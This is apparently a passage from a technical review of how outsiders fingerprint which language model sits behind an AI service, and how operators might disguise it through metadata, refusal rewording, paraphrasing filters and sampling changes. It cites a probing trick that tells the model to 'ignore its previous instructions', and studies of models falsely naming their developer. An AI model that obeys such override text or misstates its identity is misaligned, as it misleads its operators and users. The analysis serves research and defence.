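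Randomising the order of a list hides much less. Since 2023, Google's Chrome browser has shuffled the extensions, or optional features, that it lists when it opens an encrypted connection with the TLS protocol. Google did this to stop servers from relying on a fixed order, not to hide the browser. JA3, an older fingerprinting method, computes a code from the list in the order sent, so Chrome now produces a different code on almost every connection. The newer JA4 sorts the list first, so the more than a trillion possible orders of fifteen extensions all give the same code. The choice of extensions is as visible as before. An AI service could similarly shuffle the fields of its replies. This should not break clients, since OpenAI treats the order of fields as free to change, but an observer can sort the fields just as easily.

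### False values that don't fit together

Smart and colleagues also considered making every computer on a network appear to run OpenBSD, a secure operating system. They expected this to be harder than removing clues, because the false clues would have to appear in enough places to be believable.

Randomising metadata can make a service easier to recognise if the service chooses each false value separately. Suppose it imitates five providers, each with a distinctive style, and picks its header names, error format and identifier format independently at random for each reply. Only five of the 125 possible combinations match a real provider, so 96% of replies contain a mixture that none of the five would send. An observer who sees such a mixture can tell that the metadata is false. If no other service does this, the mixture also identifies the service, though it may not reveal the model.

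An operator can avoid these mixtures by choosing a complete profile at random and keeping it for a whole session. The rest of the service's behaviour then has to match that profile. For example, a service that copies Anthropic's headers stops being convincing if it accepts a setting that every Claude model rejects. The operator would also have to update each false profile whenever the real provider changed something.

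Standardising avoids this work if a common form already exists, as it largely does for AI services, since many imitate OpenAI's interface. Lin and colleagues, for example, tested ten commercial gateways through the same OpenAI-compatible address. A service that replies in this format and leaves out the optional fields will resemble many others, whichever model it runs. It is best to randomise only values that must differ from one reply to the next, such as identifiers.

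### Disguised models that users identified

In April 2025 OpenRouter, a model marketplace, offered an unreleased OpenAI model under the name Quasar Alpha. Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025) says OpenRouter's staff had about a day to find everything that might identify the source. They disguised the format of error messages and changed the message identifiers. Technical users still recognised OpenAI's tokenization and the format of the model's tool calls (requests to run other programs).

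Other accounts suggest that the disguise was also incomplete. Kilo Code, which makes a coding tool, noted in *Quasar Alpha*, written before the reveal, that an identifier in OpenRouter's record of each answer had the same form as OpenAI's. A developer's blog, 16x Prompt, reported that the identifier began with "chatcmpl-" and described this prefix as unique to OpenAI. Perhaps the staff overlooked this second copy of the identifier or changed it only after users had seen it. Kilo Code also found that the model accepted a "name" field that only OpenAI and xAI supported. It concluded that the model either belonged to OpenAI or came from somebody trying hard to imitate OpenAI's API.

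OpenRouter's *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025) confirmed that both disguised models were tests of GPT-4.1. The metadata had pointed to the right developer but not to the exact model, and some users had guessed a version of o4-mini, another OpenAI model. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from companies with products to promote. Roo Code describes no before-and-after test like the one Smart and colleagues ran with Nmap, so the episode cannot show how many observers the changed identifiers and errors misled.

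A model name left in a response can also reveal that the provider has substituted another model. In February 2026 a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed that it had become slower and felt different. The user turned on logging and posted the result on the forum Hacker News, in *Ask HN* (2026). The tool should have been using GPT-5.3-Codex, but the model field in the response read "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". Without that field, the user would have had only a suspicion. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* confirms that the company rerouted some GPT-5.3-Codex requests as a security measure, and that it was still adding notices about this to its products. It does not discuss the user's log, but the log is consistent with the policy.

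Cursor's Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, and VentureBeat reported that an identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl" appeared in a request sent by Cursor's own program. Cleaning the responses would not have hidden it. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and soon did the same for Composer 2. A more reliable remedy is to give the program on the user's computer a neutral name for the model and translate it on the server, where the user cannot see the real name.

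Metadata can also mislead an observer even when nobody has falsified it. In August 2026, testers disagreed about whether an anonymous model called Ox Alpha came from Z.ai, Xiaomi or another developer. SiliconANGLE reported that one reading of its tokenizer pointed to an encoding made by OpenAI, which would be odd for a Chinese model. A tester who had compared technical fingerprints warned that a match proves only shared infrastructure, since a lab can run two different models on the same system.

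### What customers lose

Identifiers are mainly useful when something goes wrong. OpenAI recommends that customers record the identifier of each request so that support staff can trace failures. Customers can also attach their own identifier, which works even when no reply arrives. A service that hides its supplier could keep a private table linking each random identifier to the supplier's original. Its staff could then still trace requests, but the service would have to store and protect the table.

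Error formats are harder to change because programs act on them. LiteLLM is a widely used gateway, and its release notes *v1.101.0rc1* describe a switch from OpenAI's error format to Anthropic's on one route and warn that clients written for the old format must adapt. Clients can adapt to a single announced change, but not to a format that varies from one reply to the next. Anthropic advises developers to act on an error's type rather than its message, which leaves a service fairly free to reword messages. Status codes can be varied less freely because Anthropic's client library automatically retries after rate limits and server errors. A randomly chosen code could make it repeat a request that can never succeed, or abandon one that would have succeeded on a retry.

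The same library follows the "retry-after" header, which specifies how long a client should wait after reaching a limit. If the header is missing, the library waits longer after each failure, and these waits may be too short or too long. Without the figures for remaining requests and tokens, customers discover a limit only when they reach it. A company that resells a model can replace its supplier's figures with its own, since it has to divide its allowance among its customers anyway.

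Token counts are the most difficult field to hide because customers pay by the token. Lin and colleagues calculate what a request should cost from the numbers of input, cached and output tokens and the price of each, and a customer needs all three counts to check a bill. Adding noise to the counts doesn't help much. Errors that average zero leave a month's bill about right, but an observer can average them away. Any other errors make somebody pay the wrong amount. A service could instead charge by the character or request and stop reporting tokens, but a user who can limit an answer to 20 tokens will still see where the twentieth one ends, which depends on the tokenizer.

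## Changing the wording of refusals and self-descriptions

Even after a service has cleaned up its metadata, the text its model writes can still identify the model. Refusals of harmful requests and replies to questions such as "Which model are you?" are especially revealing. Software can recognise both fairly easily, so a service can replace them and leave its other answers unchanged.

### Why these answers differ between models

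Each developer trains its models to refuse harmful requests using its own examples and rules. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 12 models, four of which they tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o refused 144 times without giving a reason, and 72% of those refusals used the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Llama 3.1 8B's stock phrase was "I can't fulfill that request."

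Newer models vary their wording more and usually explain themselves, but they still have recognisable habits. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned its role or nature as an AI in 68% of its refusals, while no other model did so in more than 10%. GPT-4o apologised in 94% of refusals and GPT-5.3 in 4%. When the researchers repeated the experiment on most of the models with a partly different set of requests, the percentages changed by only 3.4 percentage points on average. The researchers did not try to identify models, but LLMmap looks for stable differences of this kind.

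Refusal behaviour also survives many changes to a model. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) recorded models' internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and used the average difference between the two as a fingerprint. This fingerprint matched all 76 modified models they tested to the correct base family. Someone who sees only a service's answers cannot use this method, because it requires the model's weights.

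Self-descriptions can identify a model even when they are false. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models claimed to come from the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) asked 16 models about their identity indirectly, for example inside a story or a picture. The share of conversations in which a model plainly claimed a false identity ranged from 0% to 82%. It fell from 61% to 11% between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus, so false claims may also help distinguish versions of the same model.

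Evasive replies can be distinctive too. When Pasquini and colleagues asked Google's Gemma models about themselves, the models declined to reveal anything that might compromise their "internal architecture or development process", an answer no other model in the study gave. If the operator puts a false name in the system prompt, the observer can still tell the model to ignore its previous instructions. Adding such a command to a question about the model's creator raised LLMmap's accuracy by 4%.

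### LLMmap's defence

Pasquini and colleagues also tested a defence against their own tool. They assumed that the defender knows which kinds of question LLMmap asks. Blocking the exact questions would achieve little, since an observer can rephrase them, so the defence checks the model's answers instead:

1. The model answers the question as usual.
2. The service searches the answer for the name of the model or its developer, and for typical refusal phrases such as "I cannot provide".
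3. If it finds a match, it discards the answer and sends a replacement.

The two replacements they tried were the fixed sentence "I cannot answer that." and an answer to the same question from a model chosen at random from the 42 in the study.

The defence targeted three of LLMmap's eight standard questions, two about the model's identity or creator and one about how to build a bomb. Both versions cut LLMmap's accuracy from 95.3% to below 48%.

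Borrowing an answer from a randomly chosen model worked better than giving a fixed sentence. A borrowed answer adds false evidence, while a fixed sentence only withholds evidence and leaves the observer with the other answers. Suppose the service runs Gemma and the random draw picks Phi-3-mini, which tends to call itself GPT-4. The observer's classifier has learned that this mistake is typical of Phi-3-mini, so it becomes more likely to pick Phi-3-mini instead of Gemma.

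This advantage probably depends on the observer not expecting the defence. An observer who retrained their classifier on the replaced answers would learn that this service's refusals and self-descriptions could come from any model in the pool, and would give them little weight. The two versions would then remove much the same evidence and should work about equally well. An observer could also detect the random version by asking the same question several times, because the service would keep naming different creators. Pasquini and colleagues did not report testing a retrained classifier.

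The search for names could reveal the model's developer. If the service looked only for its own supplier's name, an observer could ask a series of harmless questions, each with a different AI company as the answer. The one company the service never named would be the supplier. To prevent this, the service has to search for the name of every likely developer, which means replacing harmless answers more often.

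### Asking different questions

An observer can also avoid the defence. Pasquini and colleagues replaced the identity questions and harmful requests with other kinds of questions, and regained accuracy comparable to that of the original eight prompts.

The service could extend its defence to these questions as well, but it would soon be refusing requests users expect it to answer. For example, one of LLMmap's standard questions is whether climate change is a pressing global issue. Everyday requests can also identify a model if the observer sends enough of them, so no list of suspicious questions would be complete.

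A further experiment by Pasquini and colleagues suggests that a model's fingerprint depends little on its refusals. They measured how far the LLMmap signatures of five modified versions of Llama 3.1 8B had moved from the original's. One version had lost its refusals after being trained to answer harmful requests. Its signature was the closest to the original's, because it answered most other questions as before. A version trained on medical data had moved furthest. It claimed that OpenAI had developed it, and it still refused harmful requests but in a different style. Broad retraining therefore disguised the model better than removing its refusals did, though it also changed how the model answered everything else.

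### What each replacement leaves visible

A service that wants to hide only the wording of its refusals can choose among several replacements.

| Replacement | What it hides | What remains visible |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed sentence | The model's wording | Which requests the model refuses |
| A randomly chosen template | The model's wording | Which requests the model refuses, and the set of templates |
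| A refusal by a separate guardrail | The model's wording and decisions, wherever the guardrail steps in first | The guardrail's decisions and style, and the model's own refusals of whatever the guardrail lets through |

Rewording refusals does not change which requests a model refuses, and an observer can learn a lot about the model from that pattern. In the tests by Li, Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o refused 20% of the requests for specialised advice and Llama 3.1 70B refused 80%. These rates are rough because there were only about ten such requests. If they held for a larger set, an observer trying to tell the two models apart could send nine requests and count the refusals. Five or more would point to Llama, and the observer would be wrong about 2% of the time.

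Random templates have little advantage over a fixed sentence. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on 15 hand-written refusals in different styles, to reduce refusals of harmless requests rather than to hide the model. These models refused fewer harmless requests than models trained on one stock sentence, although training on explanations alone worked better. A service could draw from a similar list each time it refuses, but an observer would see all 15 templates after about 50 refusals on average. The list could then identify the service if nobody else used it, whereas a fixed sentence shared by many services would not.

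Templates also have to replace the whole refusal. The training data for *Refuse without Refusal* paired each template with an unchanged explanation. If a service likewise changed only the opening sentence, the explanation would still be in the model's own style.

A guardrail is a separate program, often a small language model, that checks requests before they reach the main model or answers before they reach the user. If it is stricter than the main model, most of the refusals users see will come from the guardrail. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an outsider can often identify the guardrail from which requests a service refuses, however the refusals are worded. This reveals part of the serving system, though not the main model.

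Refusals can also carry metadata. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when a safety classifier stops an answer from Claude, the API marks it with the stop reason "refusal" and adds a category and an explanation. A company that resells Claude under another name would have to remove or translate these fields as well as replace the text.

### Filtering questions by subject

Many services have a narrow purpose, such as helping a shop's customers, and can reject anything unrelated to it. Li, Zhang and Meng, who developed AdaptPrint, tested how well three common filters catch fingerprinting questions. The filters look for prompt injection (text meant to override the model's instructions), jailbreaks (attempts to get around its safety rules) and off-topic questions. The researchers compared AdaptPrint's opening questions with those of LLMmap and two other methods: MET, whose questions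 are based on Wikipedia, and ZeroPrint, which asks about computer code. For the off-topic filter, they used services with 18 different system prompts.

| Filter | LLMmap questions blocked | MET | ZeroPrint | AdaptPrint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 3 of 8 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 48 |
| Jailbreak | 4 of 8 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 48 |
| Off-topic | 133 of 144 | 399 of 450 | 112 of 180 | 3 of 54 |

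The off-topic filter would let through, on average, fewer than one of LLMmap's eight questions per service. It does much less against AdaptPrint's on-topic questions, since a cooking assistant, for example, needs to answer sensible questions about cooking. A separate check flagged only about 1% of the service's answers to AdaptPrint as potentially harmful, mostly medical and fitness advice.

These figures count blocked questions and do not measure how accurately each method identified the model afterwards. They still suggest that an off-topic filter is an easy way to defend against an observer who uses a fixed list of questions. Such a filter is less useful for a general-purpose assistant, since almost any question is on topic.

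### What users lose

The fixed sentence in LLMmap's defence is close to the kind of refusal that users like least. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people each rated eight exchanges with a chatbot, whose replies ranged from a flat "I can't answer that" to full compliance. Partial compliance, which gives general information but leaves out potentially harmful details, reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. People's reactions depended far more on the reply than on whether the study had given them a harmless or a harmful motive for asking.

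A partly helpful answer is also harder to disguise, because it may contain none of the stock phrases that LLMmap's defence searches for, and it gives the observer more of the model's own writing. A service that follows the advice of Zheng and colleagues will therefore tend to reveal more about its model.

Fixed refusals can also remove important information. Li, Wang and colleagues found that 39% of refusals included some useful alternative, such as safer information or a source of help. For example, a model may give a crisis line number to someone who asks about suicide, and a filter that replaced the answer with "I cannot answer that" would remove the number. The service could avoid this by writing a standard message for each sensitive subject and including the crisis line in the one about suicide. These messages would show observers how the service classifies requests without exposing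 its model's writing style.

Replacing a refusal with another model's answer carries a different risk, because the other model may not refuse. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 8% of the harmful requests, and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on complied with 38%. The service would need to check the replacement too, or use only models at least as strict as its own.

False alarms affect people who asked for nothing harmful. A search for "Google" would replace an answer about sharing a Google document. LLMmap's defence accepts partial matches with a model's name, and a case-insensitive search for "Phi" would also catch "Philadelphia", "graphics" and "dolphin". Lists of refusal phrases have similar problems. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a study of unnecessary refusals, counted any answer that began with "sorry" or "no," as a refusal. That rule may be adequate for research,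 but in a live service it would discard the correct answer "No, spiders are not insects." Pasquini and colleagues did not report how many harmless answers the LLMmap defence replaced.

A trained classifier should make fewer such mistakes. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) found that a classifier recognised refusals better than a list of phrases did, but warned that it might miss refusals from models other than the one it was trained on, because they may be phrased differently. This matters less to a defender, who can train the classifier on the service's own model and needs to retrain it only when that model changes.

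Even an accurate classifier would slow the service down. A developer's name or a refusal can appear in the last sentence of an answer, so the service has to check the whole answer before sending any of it, and users can no longer read it as the model writes it. Using a second model to write a replacement adds further delay, which may let an observer identify the replaced answers.

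## Rewriting or varying ordinary answers

A service that replaces its refusals and self-descriptions still sends its model's other answers unchanged, and an observer who collects enough of those answers can identify the model. To prevent this, the service has to alter text that its users want to read. It can have a second model reword each answer, or sample the first model's words more randomly.

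### Everyday questions

Pasquini and colleagues tested whether LLMmap needs unusual questions. They drew three random sets of 30 prompts from Stanford Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 everyday instructions for training language models. The prompts included "Recommend a movie for me" and "Name two nations that compete in the FIFA World Cup". They then trained LLMmap's classifier on answers to these prompts. Each prompt was less informative than any of LLMmap's eight specialised questions, but with enough prompts, accuracy still reached about 90% across the 42 models.

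Blocking suspicious questions cannot stop this observer, who asks the same questions as ordinary customers. A query limit wouldn't help much either, since many of those customers send more than 30 queries.

Longer answers reveal more about which model wrote them. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3). It identified the model behind a single new answer 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was about 50% with the first token alone. In a similar test with four open models, classifiers trained on one collection of prompts scored between 88% and 99% on answers to other collections, so an observer doesn't need to know in advance what users will ask.

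The easiest defence is for an operator to tell the model in the system prompt to write differently, but this gives very little protection. When Sun and colleagues asked the four open models for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, accuracy at identifying the model fell from 96.3% to 93.0%. Asking for plain text without lists or bold type lowered it to 91.4%.

### A second model as a filter

Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025), in *Attacks & Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*, tested a more thorough defence at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The service's model answers as usual. A second model, the filter, then receives the question and the answer, with instructions to rewrite the answer to disguise which model wrote it while keeping the meaning. The user sees only the filter's version.

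The researchers used nine open models with 1.5 to 10.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Without the filter, LLMmap identified eight of them in all 20 runs and the ninth in 18. With the filter, accuracy fell to between 5% and 45%, depending on the model. For each run, the researchers chose the filter at random from the eight models that had not written the answers.

They also compared seven versions of the filter's instructions, running each version 20 times per model. LLMmap identified the model correctly in 47.4% of runs with the least effective version and 24.4% with the most effective, which told the filter it was taking part in a security exercise. Guessing among nine models would be right 11% of the time.

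The filter model also leaves its own fingerprint on the answers. LLMmap's guess was the filter model in 15% to 20% of runs, depending on the instructions. With the best instructions, the rate was 17.2%, compared with about 9% if the wrong guesses had been spread evenly over the other eight models. The true model and the filter model together accounted for about 42% of LLMmap's guesses.

It is unclear how much of this success came from rewording ordinary answers. The filter also changed refusals and self-descriptions, and in Pasquini and colleagues' own test, replacing only those had already cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. One version of the filter's instructions was to remove model names and "introduce plausible, misleading alternatives". Several versions also required it to preserve the original style, which is part of what a classifier learns.

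The filter may be less effective against other questions. Kurian and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to pick three effective questions from a pool of 50 about AI, ethics and general tasks. A classifier trained on these three was 93.9% accurate without the filter. With the filter, it misidentified each model in 5 to 15 of 20 runs, so its accuracy was still between 25% and 75%.

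### Observers who expect the filter

Kurian and colleagues reported no test in which the observer retrained on filtered answers. Their observer had learned from unfiltered text, so the results show how well the filter works against somebody who doesn't know about it. An observer who suspected filtering could pass each candidate model's answers through likely filters and train on the results.

Other studies suggest that such an observer could still learn a lot from altered answers. When Sun and colleagues had an external model rephrase or translate the answers, accuracy in identifying the original model stayed above 90%. Even with summaries, it was far above chance. Randomly shuffling the words of the original answers barely lowered accuracy, which suggests that much of the fingerprint lies in word choice rather than word order.

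Modarres and colleagues broke the evidence down by type, comparing single answers from eight models of different families. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A language model paraphrased either about a third of the sentences or the whole answer. In the harshest version, software then trimmed the beginning and end and removed the formatting, capital letters and punctuation.

| Version of the answer | Length and layout | Words and spelling patterns | Meaning (embedding) | All features combined |
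|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52% | 80% | 66% | 81% |
| A third of sentences paraphrased | 51% | 74% | 64% | 78% |
| Fully paraphrased | 48% | 68% | 58% | 72% |
| Fully paraphrased and stripped | 23% | 54% | 42% | 56% |

The combined column also includes grammatical features. An observer who trains on paraphrased text should do at least this well, because a classifier without that training would be at a disadvantage.

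These figures are for one answer, but an observer can ask for more. Suppose a classifier is right 56% of the time, and its mistakes are independent across answers and spread evenly over the other seven models. A vote over five answers would then be right about 83% of the time. Real mistakes tend to repeat, so the gain would be smaller, but answers stripped this severely would be barely readable anyway.

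Modarres and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all eight models' answers to each question and subtracted this average from each embedding, which removes what the answers share because of the topic. On fully paraphrased text, the resulting embeddings alone identified the model 75% of the time. This method gives active observers a further advantage, because they can put the same question to every candidate model, which someone who only finds stored answers usually cannot do.

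An observer may be able to identify the model by repeating the test, even without retraining. Kurian and colleagues warn that the true model or the filter may be named more often than any other model, even if the true model is named only 30% of the time. At 24.4% accuracy, an observer who ran LLMmap 100 times would see the true model about 24 times, and each of the other eight about nine times if the mistakes were evenly spread. Repeating the test would fail for the model that LLMmap recognised in only 5% of runs, unless the observer had retrained.

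*AttnDiff* (2026), which proposes a fingerprint based on a model's internal workings, includes a test in which rewriting had much less effect. The test used a small model, WizardMath-7B, to paraphrase the answers of suspected copies, then measured how similar their LLMmap signatures remained to a reference, with 1 being a perfect match. Similarity fell only from 0.954 to 0.948 for one model, CodeLlama-7B, and from 0.923 to between 0.885 and 0.893 for a distilled model. These figures don't contradict Kurian and colleagues' results, because they measure similarity rather than correct identifications, and a small drop in similarity can still make another model the closest match if its signature is also close to the reference.

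### Changed meanings and longer waits

Kurian and colleagues checked whether the filter preserved meaning by converting each answer into a vector before and after filtering, then computing the cosine similarity between the two. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. With the best instructions, the average similarity was 0.956.

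This shows that the reworded answers stayed on topic, but not that they stayed correct. "Take 5 mg twice a day" and "Take 50 mg twice a day" have nearly the same words and topic, so an embedding model will usually place them close together. Replacing "<" with "<=" in a program can introduce a bug while barely changing the text. An average can also hide a few badly damaged answers among many good ones. To measure the damage, a tester would have to run the code before and after filtering, and check that every number, name and quotation stayed the same.

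The similarity score also did little to separate good instructions from bad ones. Kurian and colleagues ranked the seven versions by weighting similarity equally with the share of runs in which LLMmap failed. Similarity varied only from 0.944 to 0.968, so the ranking depended almost entirely on how often LLMmap failed.

The researchers acknowledge that the filter often changes an answer's structure and exact wording, which doesn't suit every purpose. They suggest rejecting any version that is not similar enough to the original and generating another, which requires more model calls. They also tried using a third model to judge the filter's output, but it scored inconsistently and slowed the system. A service could protect code, numbers and quotations by leaving them out of the filtering, but any clues they contain would remain.

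The filter also makes users wait longer. If each model writes a token every 30 ms, a 500-token answer takes 15 seconds, but the user can normally start reading almost at once. The filter needs the whole answer before it can start, so the user waits at least 15 seconds for the first word and 30 for the last. The service pays for about twice as many output tokens, plus the input tokens for the filter's instructions, the question and the answer. A smaller filter would be faster and cheaper, as Kurian and colleagues suggest, but it may be more likely to garble a difficult answer.

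Rewording one sentence at a time would restore some of the streaming. A 20-token sentence takes 0.6 seconds to write, so the filter could start after that. However, it could no longer change the order of the points or the length of the whole answer, or drop a habitual closing remark, and these features may all help identify the model.

A service can instead reword the user's question and leave the answer alone, so that the answer can stream normally. Shao and colleagues tested this against their own method, ZeroPrint, using rewording models with 0.5, 1 and 2 billion parameters, and the fingerprints remained very similar. ZeroPrint measures how much the meaning of the answer changes when the question changes slightly, and rewording both versions of a question preserves most of the difference between them. A more basic weakness is that the original model still writes every word the user sees.

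### Varying the temperature

A service can add randomness without a second model by changing how the first one picks its tokens. The model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The serving system divides the scores by the temperature T and converts them into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ (sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model opens 60% of its answers with "Certainly", 30% with "Sure" and 10% with "Absolutely". At 0.5 the shares become 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they become 47%, 33% and 19%. "Certainly" remains the most likely opening at every temperature. The shares approach equality only as the temperature grows without limit, but then every token in the vocabulary becomes almost equally likely and the model writes nonsense.

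Another setting, top-p, discards unlikely tokens. At 0.9, the system keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. A service could draw temperature and top-p at random for each session, but the evidence suggests this would hide little. Li and colleagues ran AdaptPrint against services at six combinations of temperature (0 to 0.9) and top-p (0.9 to 1). They tested six models behind a software assistant and six behind a shopping assistant, and found the method effective at all six combinations. The candidate models always ran at temperature zero, so the observer did not need to know the service's settings.

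Sun and colleagues' results help explain why. They tried to tell apart answers that Llama 3.1 8B had written under different sampling methods. Their best accuracy for any pair of methods was 59.6%, against 50% for guessing. With five temperatures from 0 to 1, accuracy was 37.9%, against 20% for guessing. If an answer at temperature 0 looks much like one at temperature 1, changing the temperature will not make one model's writing look like another's.

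A service that runs its own model could also add noise to the logits. Shao and colleagues added normally distributed noise with standard deviations of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, and ZeroPrint's fingerprints again stayed very similar. This was a mild test, since a logit shift of 0.15 changes a token's weight by only about 16%. More noise would hide the fingerprint better, but it would also make the model choose worse words, including where only one word or digit is correct.

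### One-word answers

Rewording can change even less when an answer is only one word long. In *One Token Is Enough*, Tomáš Bruckner asked 165 models ten questions with one-word answers, in four languages. The questions included asking for a random number, a random animal, a favourite colour and the result of a coin flip. Bruckner asked each question up to 30 times per language at temperature 1 and recorded how often each answer came up. Collecting all the answers cost under $35.

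Models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ. When asked for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53, while GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57. For a typical question, a model gave its most common answer 71% of the time.

To compare two models, Bruckner used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 when they have no answer in common. The median divergence was 0.075 between two halves of one model's answers to a question and 0.489 between answers from two different models. The main test was whether a service runs a particular model, rather than which of many it runs. With all 40 combinations of question and language, Bruckner could set a threshold that wrongly rejected 7.3% of true claims and accepted the same share of false ones.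 With eight combinations, or about 120 one-word answers, both error rates were 10.6%.

The method can suggest which model is behind a brand name. The company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model, but Palmyra X5's answers were as similar to those of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B as two samples from a single model usually are to each other. This is strong statistical evidence that the two models are connected, though it doesn't show how Writer built Palmyra X5.

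Paraphrasing cannot disguise an answer of "47", because an observer can convert "forty-seven" back to the numeral. Bruckner's software similarly standardised capital letters, punctuation and different writing systems for numbers. The defender has to change the answer itself, and the new number has to come from an ordinary random number generator, because using another language model would only replace the first model's biases with those of the second.

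It also has to replace nearly every answer. If a model always outputs 42 and the service replaces 90% of its answers with fair random numbers, 42 will still appear about 11% of the time instead of 1%. In 30 questions, the observer would expect to see it about three times, whereas a fair generator would usually not produce it at all.

For numbers and coin flips, this defence improves the service, since a user who asks for a random number presumably wants one. But recognising every such request is difficult, because an observer can ask for a lottery pick, a seat number or a name for a cat, in any language. Bruckner argues that the fingerprint belongs to the distribution of answers rather than to one wording of the question, but leaves a direct test with paraphrased questions to future work. For animals and cities, the service would also need a list to draw from, and an unusual list could help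 identify the service.

Some services are naturally less exposed to Bruckner's method because the observer chooses the system prompt and temperature, which an API allows but a shop's chat window does not. The method also excludes models that always reason before answering, because their final answers come from a different process. Those answers may still have their own recognisable distribution, so switching on reasoning is not a proven defence. Changing the host is not a proven defence either. When two companies served the same model, the median divergence over all questions was 0.227, about half the 0.463 between different models.

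### Random sequences

In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) use the same weakness to learn even more about a service. They wanted to help regulators check whether a model still runs with the settings it had during an audit. They ask the model for a random sequence of 500 symbols, each of which is one of two words, such as "car" and "sun", and convert the reply into zeros and ones. They then compute 57 statistics for each sequence. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a standard set of tests for random number generators, which supplies 31 of the statistics. Others include the sequence's length and how often it switches symbols. A classifier based on decision trees compares these statistics with those of earlier sequences from known services.

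The test covered 237 combinations of model and settings, built from 25 open models. With 32 sequences, the method identified the exact combination 77% of the time. LLMmap, retrained for this task, reached at most 33%. Most mistakes were between combinations that shared a model but differed in, for instance, the system prompt. The method named the wrong base model only about 1% as often as random guessing would, so it identifies the model much more reliably than the exact combination. It did poorly on combinations missing from its list, flagging only 41% of them as unknown, and 77% of its "unknown" verdicts were wrong.

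An earlier version of the paper reported 96.2% accuracy with eight sequences. According to an erratum, the software had filled missing values with an average for each combination, calculated before it split the data into training and test sets, so the classifier could identify the correct combination from the filled-in values. Without this error, the original method scored 24.6%, and the improved one scores 60.1% with eight sequences.

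Temperature has more effect here than on ordinary prose. For models without a system prompt, the method identified 97.7% of set-ups at a temperature of 0.4 and 71.5% at 1.0. The protection is limited because, as Richardeau and colleagues found, the two symbols in the sequences were rarely close to equally likely, so random sampling often had little effect on which one the model produced. They also cite research in which raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 changed benchmark scores by as much as 10%.

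A paraphrasing filter cannot reword a string of cars and suns. It can only copy the string, which preserves the model's fingerprint, or write a new one, which leaves the filter's own fingerprint. Ordinary software can remove the fingerprint from the choice and order of symbols by swapping each symbol for the other with a probability of one half, independently each time. Every sequence of a given length is then equally likely, whatever the model wrote, as with the randomised TCP sequence numbers. The service must also cut or extend every sequence to the requested 500 symbols, because models miss that length in characteristic ways.

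Richardeau and colleagues consider a similar trick, in which a provider sends such requests to a real random number generator. They point out that this would be easy to notice, since the sequences would pass the NIST tests too well for a language model. Noticing it would give a regulator a useful warning but would not help an observer identify the model, and the results may not even look suspicious if the service lets its model run code. The observer would have to use tasks the service does not recognise. Richardeau and colleagues suggest asking for random graphs or for events at random times, which have many more possible forms.

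### Function and fingerprint

Pasquini and colleagues doubt that any practical defence can fully hide a model while keeping it useful. They contrast language models with operating systems, whose identifying details, such as the order of header fields, can change without affecting what the system does. A language model is recognisable by its behaviour, so disguising it would mean altering the behaviour that customers pay for.

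The rewording filter shows that not every part of a fingerprint is useful, so this argument is too strong if it is taken to mean otherwise. The filter cut an observer's accuracy from almost 100% to 24% while roughly preserving the subject and sense of the answers. Few customers care whether an answer begins with "Certainly" or "Sure". *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier could tell models apart more often than by guessing, even when they were trained from scratch on the same data. Even the random seed, a number that fixes the chance decisions made during training, contributed to the difference. Two models that differ only in their seed may do a job equally well, so some of what identifies a model is an accident of its training.

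The argument is more convincing about what remains after rewording. If someone asks for a film and the model recommends *Casablanca*, a filter that only rewords the answer leaves the recommendation as a clue to which model made it. To remove that clue, the filter has to pick a different film, which means answering the question itself. The more content the filter replaces, the more the service depends on the filter's abilities, and the more the observer sees the filter's fingerprint instead of the first model's. If the filter replaces everything, the service could run it alone and save the cost of the first model.

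A model's ability is the hardest thing to disguise. If a service solves a problem that only two or three models can solve, an observer can rule out the other models, however the solution is worded. The service could prevent this only by giving worse answers.

Bruckner makes a related argument about providers that pretend to run a better model than they do. To pass as that model on arbitrary everyday questions, a provider would have to match its distribution of answers everywhere, which in practice means running it. Hiding a model is easier than impersonating one, because the service only has to make several models look alike. It could, for example, join other services in passing all answers through the same filter, whose style wouldn't reveal which model was behind it. In a similar arrangement, Sun and colleagues' rephrasing test had an external model rewrite every candidate's answers, and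 their classifier still identified the model behind more than 90% of them.

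## Routing requests at random among several models

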